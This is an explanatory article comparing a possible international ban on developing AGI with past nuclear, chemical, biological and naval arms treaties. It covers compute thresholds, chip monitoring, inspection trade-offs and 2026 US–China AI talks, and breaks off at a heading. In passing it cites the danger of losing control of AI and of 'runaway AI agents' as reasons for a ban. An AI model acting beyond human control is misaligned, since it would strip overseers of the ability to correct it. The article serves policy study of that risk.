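# Would an agreement not to develop AGI be easier or harder to reach and keep than past weapons bans?

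## What would an agreement not to develop AGI forbid?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far better than humans at nearly all of them. Many AI companies say they want to build such systems. Some researchers, politicians and campaigners want governments to agree that nobody should, at least for now. States have tried to forgo a powerful technology only a few times, most famously in the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. No state has signed an agreement not to develop AGI, but people outside government have drafted some in enough detail to show what states would be giving up.

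### How companies make a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable AI systems of the day. A model consists of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Engineers choose a design and a large body of data, and an automated process called training then repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model's output better matches the data or scores higher under a set rule. Training a frontier model takes thousands of AI chips, which are processors specialised for AI, and usually lasts weeks or months. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them like any other file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

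Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Totals are written as powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros. More compute generally produces a more capable model. Better algorithms do too, because they get the same ability from fewer operations, and they cause most of the difficulty in writing a ban.

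### Why a ban needs a number

A treaty that banned only "AGI" would give inspectors very little to inspect. Whether a system counts as AGI depends on what it can do once finished, and a government cannot tell that from the plan for a training run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence built by present methods as a threat to human survival. Testing a model after training is too late for a ban on development, because by then the banned system exists and someone may have copied it.

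The ban would also be difficult to word. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines AGI as AI with human-level performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks". Scher and colleagues describe it as human-level performance across all cognitive domains. A system that matched good programmers, lawyers and translators but planned badly over long periods would arguably be AGI under Miotti's definition but clearly not under Scher and colleagues'. A government accused of cheating could spend years disputing whether its system was AGI.

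Both drafts therefore use a compute threshold as a stand-in for AGI. Above a set number of FLOP, states either forbid training or require developers to declare it and accept monitoring. An inspector who knows how many chips ran, how fast and for how long can calculate the most FLOP a training run could have used, without judging how capable the resulting system is. The drawback is that FLOP measures the computation used in training, while AGI is defined by ability. Miotti calls the thresholds "imperfect proxies" and provides for a yearly review, since dangerous systems will need less compute as algorithms improve. How long any fixed limit would work is a serious question. Miotti also keeps an explicit ban on AGI and ASI. That would cover a dangerous system trained below the limit, but only if the parties could agree that the system was AGI, which is the difficulty the threshold was meant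 to remove.

### The contents of the drafts

Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, had earlier proposed a treaty that would ban all AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, both civilian and military. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. States would report the locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware, set up a hotline, protect whistleblowers and negotiate the creation of an international agency to enforce the other terms.

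In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published the most complete draft so far. It keeps the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for new training, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and does not restrict smaller runs.

| Training compute | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^21 FLOP | No compute rule | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP | Developer must show safeguards | No approval or monitoring |
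| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer must show safeguards | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban on developing, possessing and using | Ban on new training |

The limit is low enough to cover existing models that hardly anyone would call AGI. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both above the limit. An agreement on these terms would therefore forbid a good deal more than AGI, since no company could train a new model comparable to some that people already use. The limit is deliberately low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and the draft treats a limit set too high as a far worse mistake than one set too low. That position is coherent, but it makes signing less attractive, above all to a government that doubts the danger.

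The draft also limits chips, which it counts in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would spare home computers and most small laboratories. Roughly, if an H100 sustains half of a nominal 10^15 operations a second, sixteen of them would perform 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks but need about four years to reach 10^24. The limit would therefore make a forbidden run impractical for a small owner, who could still do a run that required approval without getting it.

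To enforce the limit, the coalition would have to find existing chips and track new ones from the factory. The methods Scher and colleagues list are sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, power readings, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. Whether these would catch a determined cheat is disputed. Once the chips are in monitored facilities, inspectors would first determine whether the chips are running existing models, which the agreement permits, or training new ones.

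The limits on research are the most unusual part. Because better algorithms can make up for missing compute, the draft would have states outlaw research that advances frontier AI or undermines the methods for verifying compliance. It exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, intelligence and informants. It also concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and presents the limits as a reluctant choice.

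An executive council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and others could join later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. The coalition would deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement. It would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions, and if those failed, with whatever else was needed to disrupt the prohibited project. The restrictions could last for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer.

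This draft targets ASI, but in practice it is an agreement not to develop AGI, because it is meant to stop progress before anyone builds an AGI that could take over AI research and speed up the development of ASI.

### Refraining and disarming

An AGI ban would mostly require states to refrain from building something, since no system today is generally accepted as AGI. A state that refrains gives up a prospect that may be very valuable, but no existing part of its defences. A complete nuclear ban, by contrast, would require nuclear powers to disarm. Each would have to dismantle warheads it already relies on, and its rivals would have to satisfy themselves that it had hidden none.

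The drafts differ on what would happen to existing models. Miotti would ban the possession and use of systems above 10^24 FLOP as well as their development. Applied to today's models, that would mean shutting down products that companies sell and people use, which amounts to disarmament. Scher and colleagues would forbid only new training at that scale and let existing models run. But their draft also requires more than abstention, because owners would have to hand over chips they already have to monitored facilities.

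Scher and colleagues argue for stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards an agreement would also have to control inference, with more intrusive measures. Destroying a trained system would also be harder to verify than destroying a missile, which inspectors can watch a state cut up, because a state cannot easily prove that it has deleted every copy of the weights.

### Three tests of feasibility

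People who call an AGI ban feasible or hopeless are often talking about different things. An agreement has to pass three tests. First, states must want it, at least on condition that their rivals keep it too. Second, they must have some means of verification, which is any method by which one party satisfies itself that another is complying. Third, they must be able to respond to a violation within the breakout time, which runs from the start of the violation to the point at which it gives the violator its advantage. If a violator needs six months to gain that advantage and the others need a year to notice, agree and act, their response will come too late.

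The tests affect one another. Weak verification may do little harm if no state much wants the forbidden thing, but it can make states unwilling to sign if each would refrain only when sure that the other will too. Scher and colleagues think verification of their own scheme is practical, because frontier training needs thousands of costly, specialised chips. They are hopeful about enforcement, though they admit that a state already holding chips might break out quickly. But they say the political will does not exist, and that as of mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect that leaders who understood the risk would change their minds, but they offer little evidence for this in the draft.

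### Where diplomacy stands

As far as either government has disclosed, the United States and China are not negotiating any limit on AI development. They do have a dialogue and a plan for a hotline.

Chinese and American officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, within the two countries' existing trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, said he hoped to begin discussing agreements on the main risks, including runaway AI agents and non-state actors (信報財經新聞, Hong Kong, *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). Days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on "AI-related risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish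 AI dialogue*, 2026).

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House text, which has much the same content but calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". President Donald Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name does not mean that the two countries are discussing ASI in particular, let alone a ban on it. It is also unclear what the channel is for. One investor in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who would staff each end of the line.

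In a speech on 10 November 2026, Bessent said that the United States and China would next share methods of testing advanced models and alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Another account of the speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), adds that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

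Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and for AI to remain under human control. It mentions no limit on what either country may build. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The rule also covers only the use of AI, so a state could follow it and still build AGI.

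The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the dialogue was due to resume on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published any result by early December.

Of the measures in the drafts, the two countries have agreed on the hotline and almost nothing else. A supporter of a ban could still call that a beginning, since Miotti includes a hotline in his article on communicating dangers, and Scher and colleagues propose a staged plan that opens with confidence-building and transparency. But the two militaries have made slow progress on a far smaller matter, a memorandum about preventing accidents, amid differences within the American administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

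The day after the summit, Trump said that the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, as saying that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to hold talks on safeguards, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to ban artificial superintelligence (ASI), VOA reports, while Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

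## Why have some weapons bans held while others failed?

Rival states rarely agree to limit weapons of any kind. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this puzzling because two rivals could in principle agree to the outcome an arms race would produce without paying for the weapons. Still, a few bans exist, and some have lasted for decades.

### What the treaties banned and how well they held

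The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and forbids all other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Those members may still run reactors and enrich uranium, as long as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check that none of the material goes into bombs. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, according to Scher and colleagues.

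In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 states might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Today nine have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, cheated, and announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. That is still a good record for a ban on the most destructive weapon in existence, though part of the reason is that the superpowers protected their allies and pressed them not to build bombs of their own.

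The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids members to make, hold or use chemical weapons, so states that had them had to disarm. Scher and colleagues note that members declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them. By July 2023 members had also destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Undeclared weapons have been harder to eliminate. International investigators found that Syria's forces kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, and Britain blamed Russia for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. Any member may demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, but none ever has, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

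The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. Even then the United States did not want inspections. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in a history of the Soviet programme cited in the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, conclude that Washington mainly wanted to protect its own biodefence work.

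The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in stages. SALT I, in 1972, capped the number of launchers, and each side checked the other by satellite. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991, with inspectors watching. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile. New START, the last of the series, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

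The oldest of these precedents, the Washington Treaty of 1922, capped the size of individual battleships and the total tonnage of each battle fleet. It allowed Japan three tons for every five that Britain or the United States could have. The London Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships. Neither treaty provided for inspections. The limits held for over a decade, apart from small excesses in tonnage, until Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

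The naval treaties and the biological convention both lacked inspections, yet the naval limits held for years while the biological ban failed almost at once, so inspections alone do not explain this record. How a ban ends also matters. Japan gave two years' notice before leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, and the United States gave six months' before leaving the INF Treaty, so their rivals had warning. Secret cheating is more dangerous because the other side keeps complying after its rival has stopped.

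### A model of when a deal holds

Coe and Vaynman imagine two states, A and B. B could build a new weapon. A would be worse off if B had it, and could respond with sanctions, an attack or weapons of its own. A can also buy B's restraint by offering better terms on whatever the two are disputing. Time passes in short periods, and in each one B decides whether to try to build the weapon in secret. A deal without inspections will hold only if

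δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

where

- τ (tau) is the chance that A detects an attempt in the period when it happens;
- λ (lambda) is the chance that one period's attempt produces the weapon;
- k is what the attempt costs B;
- S is the value the deal saves, by sparing both sides the arms race or war they would otherwise have;
- W − V is the prize for cheating, with W standing for B's prospects once it has the weapon and V for its prospects if the deal collapses first;
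- δ (delta) is the weight B gives to the next period compared with this one, a little below 1.

The right-hand side is B's expected gain from one period of cheating, which is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it, minus the cost. The left-hand side is B's expected loss. A can offer at most S as a reward for restraint, because beyond that A would do better with no deal. B loses the reward if the attempt fails and A notices, or if it succeeds, since a state with a new weapon will want its rival to know.

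Suppose, using invented numbers, that δ is 0.98, λ is 0.1, k is 0.2 and S is 2. To deter B, A needs about a 33% chance of detecting an attempt if the prize is 10, and about an 89% chance if it is 20. If the prize is 25, even certain detection would not deter B, because a 10% chance of success is worth more than everything B would forfeit.

That last result depends on the length of a period, which in practice means how long A takes to notice and respond. Coe and Vaynman assume that periods are short enough for little to happen before A can react. If each period were a tenth as long, λ would fall to about 0.01 and k to 0.02, while δ would rise to 0.998. A detection rate of about 11% per period would then be enough to sustain a ban, even with a prize of 25. In this model, a huge prize rules out a ban only when detection or response is slow.

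If satellites and spies cannot detect enough, B can admit inspectors, which raises τ. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether B was cheating, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of an attempt to cheat at once and could respond as it would have without a deal, so signing would leave A no worse off.

Real inspectors see other things as well. They may learn where a base is vulnerable, or how few shells are in the depot. Coe and Vaynman's central idea is therefore the transparency-security trade-off, the problem that access sufficient to prove compliance may also reveal secrets a rival can exploit. A deal with inspections must pass the test above at the higher detection rate, with S and V adjusted for any harsher punishment that the inspectors' knowledge makes possible. It must also satisfy

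1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here X is what A could get from a conflict if it used what its inspectors had learned. The disputed issues are worth 1 in each period, so their total value over all future periods is 1/(1 − δ). The left-hand side adds together the best that each state could do by breaking the deal openly. The 1 stands for the current period, which the two have already divided. A could attack or arm using its new knowledge, and B could throw the inspectors out and start building. If the left-hand side is greater than the total value, no division of the issues will keep both states in the deal.

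With δ at 0.98, the total is 50. Suppose that without a deal A would get 28 and B would get 20, so a deal saves 2. If the prize is 10, the second condition allows inspections to improve A's position in a conflict by at most about 1.2. If the prize is 20, that limit falls to about 0.2. A bigger prize therefore makes a deal harder in two ways, because A needs to see more and B can safely show less.

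### Evidence from Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

After the Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the premises of his Special Security Office. Inspectors had good reason to search that office because it had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam's life while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

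The recordings are strong evidence of why Iraq resisted, but weaker evidence for Coe and Vaynman's further claim that Iraq and the United States would have avoided war if inspections had been harmless. An American government that wanted Saddam gone might have gone to war even with proof that he had disarmed.

Between the wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies, because they could check limits on battleships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and a country with conscription could call up its trained men at short notice. Only inspectors could have checked limits on those forces, and Britain refused to admit them. Its Admiralty had let some stocks of war material run dangerously low and was relying on other countries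 not to know. Inspections would also have shown France, which counted on a British guarantee against German attack, how little that guarantee was worth. American officials similarly worried about what Japan might learn of their defences in the Philippines.

The INF negotiations are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison from the Cold War. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later concluded that they could not accept such inspections at their own plants. One difficulty was a Soviet factory that made both a missile the treaty would ban and a similar-looking one it would permit. Opening every missile that left the factory would have exposed the permitted missile's design. In the second round, American negotiators asked for access to a single production plant and devised a sensor that could identify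 a banned missile without revealing how the others worked. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

The sensor fits the theory well because it reduced what inspectors would learn about anything else. The change of mind in Moscow fits less well, because Soviet leaders had changed their opinion of the risk while their missiles stayed much the same. Coe and Vaynman count that as the trade-off becoming milder. But if the trade-off is as severe as leaders believe it to be, almost any political change can be counted as evidence for the theory.

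The three arms races studied account for nearly 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the cases, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Still, British, American, Soviet and Iraqi officials all worried about the trade-off, in very different circumstances, and often said so in private. It is clearly a common obstacle, though nobody can say how often it was decisive.

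### Why some technologies are easier to limit

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties to identify which technologies make the trade-off severe. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a forbidden use of a technology from a permitted one. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two are hard to tell apart. Integration is how widely the civilian economy and the armed forces use the technology. Inspectors who look closely at a widely used technology will learn a great deal that has nothing to do with the treaty.

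The two researchers then classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, since the industrial revolution. Some changed over time and count more than once, so there are 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
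| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones. Almost no agreements |

The only agreement in the last group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no means of verification.

States can agree to limit a technology even when its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, as they have with nuclear technology. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and nobody can tell from the outside which it is doing. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity, so an inspector who sees everything inside one learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials considered the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, they feared that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade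 secrets, but they raised no wider military objection.

Space weapons, by contrast, became harder to tell apart from peaceful spacecraft. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections, when American intelligence was confident it could recognise a Soviet bomb in space. During the 1970s satellites took on many more tasks, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators kept asking for the Space Shuttle to count as a weapon, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it wasn't one. This is some of the best evidence in the study, because the technology changed while the two rivals and the domain stayed the same. However, relations between the rivals also changed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

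The classification depends heavily on judgement. Vaynman and Volpe chose the categories, placed the technologies in them and interpreted the negotiations, and one of their four groups has only two members. Two studies that Vaynman co-wrote also differ on the inspections that the Allies imposed on Germany after the First World War. Coe and Vaynman treat the inspections as proof that close supervision worked, because the British and French thought it did. Vaynman and Volpe's appendix describes inspectors struggling to tell military from civilian machinery across some 7,000 factories, while the firm Rheinmetall made artillery under cover of railway work. If the second account is right, even very intrusive inspections may miss cheating when the forbidden activity looks like ordinary industry.

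The studies also disagree about why talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 but SALT I succeeded eight years later. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the fact that the superpowers had begun putting missiles in underground silos, which looked nothing like the launch pads of a space programme. Both changes happened in the same few years, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more. The case does suggest that a ban can become easier to check either because states improve their sensors or because what is banned becomes easier to recognise.

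A third way is to ban more than the dangerous thing. Coe and Vaynman observe in a note that the interwar powers could have outlawed all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Inspectors would not have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but the ban would have enormously disrupted ordinary life. The low compute thresholds in the draft AGI agreements work on the same principle. Coe and Vaynman's model does not cover such agreements, and they call for further research on them.

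The dataset provides no direct test of a treaty on AI chips either, because Vaynman and Volpe left out semiconductors and high-performance computers, which aren't weapons. They would have classed both as widely used, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart. Technologies with that combination have almost no agreements. But they warn against reading much into the lack of treaties on chips and computers, since states had little reason to want any.

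### Does domestic politics decide?

Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. According to Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt a government should tolerate, and neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year still allowed underground tests.

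Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley summarises, concludes from disputes like this that the known limits of instruments rule out some positions but do not determine how much risk a government should accept. Opponents of the test ban correctly pointed out that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. They then assumed the most favourable rock and the easiest construction, and argued that any chance of evasion was too much. Supporters stressed how difficult such concealment would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. More seismology would not have ended the argument, because the two camps disagreed about how reliable verification had to be.

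Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks and doves could fight over the number of inspections only because inspections were risky. If inspections had been harmless, both governments could have accepted as many as the most suspicious politician wanted. This is a good reply to the claim that technology is irrelevant, but it explains less well why the talks stalled between three and seven inspections a year. If the Soviet government was prepared to admit foreign inspectors three times a year, four more visits would probably not have revealed vastly more, although the two sides also disagreed about how the inspections would work. Some proposals were also insincere. According to the same appendix, American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would have refused at home, confident that Moscow would say no and look bad for it.

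Politics also matters before anyone discusses inspections. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) argues that both governments must first be open to a deal, and that today's great powers are not, because their leaders do not see the consequences of failing to agree as serious enough. In the Cold War, it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to change that. Governments are also wary of seeming keen, in case the other side demands concessions on other issues. In the terms of the model, S depends on how much harm leaders expect from competition, so better sensors will not produce a treaty if leaders expect little harm.

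The nuclear precedent is discouraging for an AGI ban. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them note that there is no consensus about the dangers of AI comparable to the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. In another, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

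The political objection is therefore partly right, because technology did not determine whether governments wanted limits or how much doubt they would tolerate. But it did affect how much they had to reveal to satisfy each other, which is why they reached a treaty on battleships in the interwar years but not one on aircraft.

### Where the features of AGI fit in

Nobody has measured any of the model's quantities for AGI, but we can reason about whether each feature would raise or lower them.

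| Feature of AGI | Likely effect in the model | Effect on a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with civilian AI | Lowers τ and raises X, because inspectors must look closely at valuable sites | Harder |
| Need for specialised chips | Raises τ | Easier |
| Falling computing requirements | Lower τ and k, raise λ | Harder over time |
| Ability to do human work | Lowers S, because restraint has a price; raises W | Harder |
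| Danger of losing control | Raises S, lowers W | Easier, if leaders believe in it |
| Prize for being first | Raises W − V | Harder |
| Few could build it | Raises τ, because there are fewer projects to watch | Easier |

The entry on human work shows a difference from past bans. Coe and Vaynman treat arming as pure waste, so a deal always saves something. That assumption is reasonable for nerve gas, which has no use in peacetime. But states that gave up AGI would also give up any benefits it might have brought to medicine, industry and public finances. If they valued those benefits highly enough, S would be negative and they would not reach a deal, however much inspection it allowed.

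The danger of losing control can discourage or encourage cheating, so its effect is less straightforward than the table suggests. If an uncontrolled AI could ruin everyone, a race is worse for both sides and a deal saves more. But a worse race also lowers V for a would-be cheat, which enlarges the prize, W − V. The danger discourages cheating only if the cheat expects to face it too. A government that feared its rival's AGI but trusted its own engineers would have a stronger motive to cheat than if the danger didn't exist.

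The model also leaves out progress that carries over between attempts. In Coe and Vaynman's version, a failed attempt leaves B no closer to the weapon next time, and λ stays constant. But AI research and chips accumulate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two countries that stop advancing their AI together while their stocks of chips keep growing. One starts six months behind. If it cheats on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. If it waits two years, it needs less than six, because it has far more computing power by then. The time available for a response has more than halved although neither country has broken the agreement, so monitoring has to improve just to keep the deal as safe as it was. These numbers come from an imagined scenario and are not forecasts. The direction of the effect is more reliable, since any pause that lets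 chips accumulate will shorten the time a cheat needs. Nuclear treaties have had a milder form of this problem, as better centrifuges made uranium enrichment faster, but only over decades.

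## Can AGI development be told apart from permitted AI?

Vaynman and Volpe found that states rarely manage to limit technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike and which are used throughout the economy. AI in general has both properties. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this and think that arms control for AI as a whole would probably fail. But they claim that a project to build ASI would be "highly distinguishable from civilian AI applications" and not integrated with the economy, and that verification has worked in the past under these conditions. If they are right, negotiators could ban ASI projects without restricting ordinary AI.

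### Why an ASI project might stand out

Their main reason is that, with present methods, an ASI project would need the largest data centres, full of chips that an observer could identify as AI chips. A hospital's program for reading X-rays does not need a data centre like that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly argues that verification would be much easier if an agreement covered only the most capable systems.

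Katzke and Futerman also argue that no economy depends on ASI, because nobody has built it. Inspectors looking for an ASI project would therefore have less reason to see how a country's industry and armed forces work. A state could protect its secrets further with "relatively minor efforts", such as keeping the chips that train ASI away from those that run AI for its military.

Katzke and Futerman's appeal to history is less accurate. Few of the 24 technologies that Vaynman and Volpe studied are both easy to recognise and little integrated. Most successful agreements, including those on warships and nuclear technology, covered technologies with just one of these properties. This helps Katzke and Futerman's case, because an ASI project would need only one of the two properties to be comparable to the technologies that most successful agreements covered.

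### The same chips, staff and models

Inspectors would have trouble telling ASI development from permitted AI because they would see only chips, buildings and people, all of which the economy already uses. Daley points out that a single cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Separating these uses may not be easy. Scher and colleagues ask states for something simpler, which is to keep AI chips apart from other computers. They concede that companies often house the two together and that moving them could be more trouble than monitoring a mixed site.

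Permitted AI and AGI development would also need many of the same staff, so a list of who works in a laboratory would reveal little about what it is building. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical employees. They added up the contributors credited on six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 1.5, got 2,708, and then allowed for companies that publish no such list. These people make commercial products, and a government that wanted AGI would need many of them.

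The models themselves are just as ambiguous. In *The GPT Dilemma*, written while he was at OpenAI, Hickey (2024) examines foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. He finds civilian and military uses hard to separate in what goes into a model, what it can do, what people build on it and how they deploy it. A model that helps with medical diagnosis could help with battlefield triage, and one that answers customers could analyse intelligence. The more general a model is, the easier it is to convert to military use. Hickey's examples are mostly possibilities and he does not measure how hard conversion would be, but the argument is plausible because generality is what makes these models useful.

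*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further and calls it "structurally impossible" to restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI. That may well be true, but an AGI ban would avoid this most familiar part of the dual-use problem because it would apply to companies and armies alike. A government could not excuse a forbidden training run by showing that it was for a hospital.

Inspectors would have to tell AGI from less capable AI, and there is no sharp line between them. A company that improves its assistant every year does much the same work whether or not the next version will count as AGI. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, tries to draw a line by opposing AI that combines autonomy, generality and greater-than-human intelligence, while favouring AI tools. Developers could avoid that combination and still build, for example, an excellent system for designing drugs, which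 need not be general or autonomous. But autonomy and generality both come in degrees, and customers will pay for more of each.

Katzke and Futerman's claim is also weaker for AGI than for ASI. They chose ASI because it is the clearest case of a technology that might give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They say a state might instead gain its advantage from AGI by spreading it through its economy. AGI used this way would be about as integrated as a technology can be.

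### Between a missile silo and a fermenter

Daley concludes that frontier compute "sits uneasily" between missile silos and biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in one place and can be recognized from outside. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector would have to enter the building to find out. Like a silo, a large cluster of AI chips is easy to spot, but an observer cannot tell from outside what the chips are doing.

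AGI development seems hard to tell apart from permitted AI. To judge how easily observers can recognise a technology, Vaynman and Volpe consider its physical properties, how states develop it and how they deploy it, among other things. A warship differs from a merchant ship in all three respects. A frontier training run is larger than most civilian AI work, but developers would use much the same equipment and methods for AGI as for a commercial model, and could run both in the same data centres.

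Size will also become weaker evidence as companies build more large data centres to serve their customers. If an agreement permits inference at that scale, a huge data centre would not by itself show a violation, and inspectors would have to tell inference from training. One way to keep a site to inference is to allow only slow cables between its chips, because, as Scher and colleagues note, training with the algorithms of 2025 needs much faster connections than inference does. This would work less well if training came to need less communication between chips. Reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained by making many attempts at a task and being rewarded for the good ones, already blurs the difference, because generating the attempts is itself inference.

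### Three ways to draw a line

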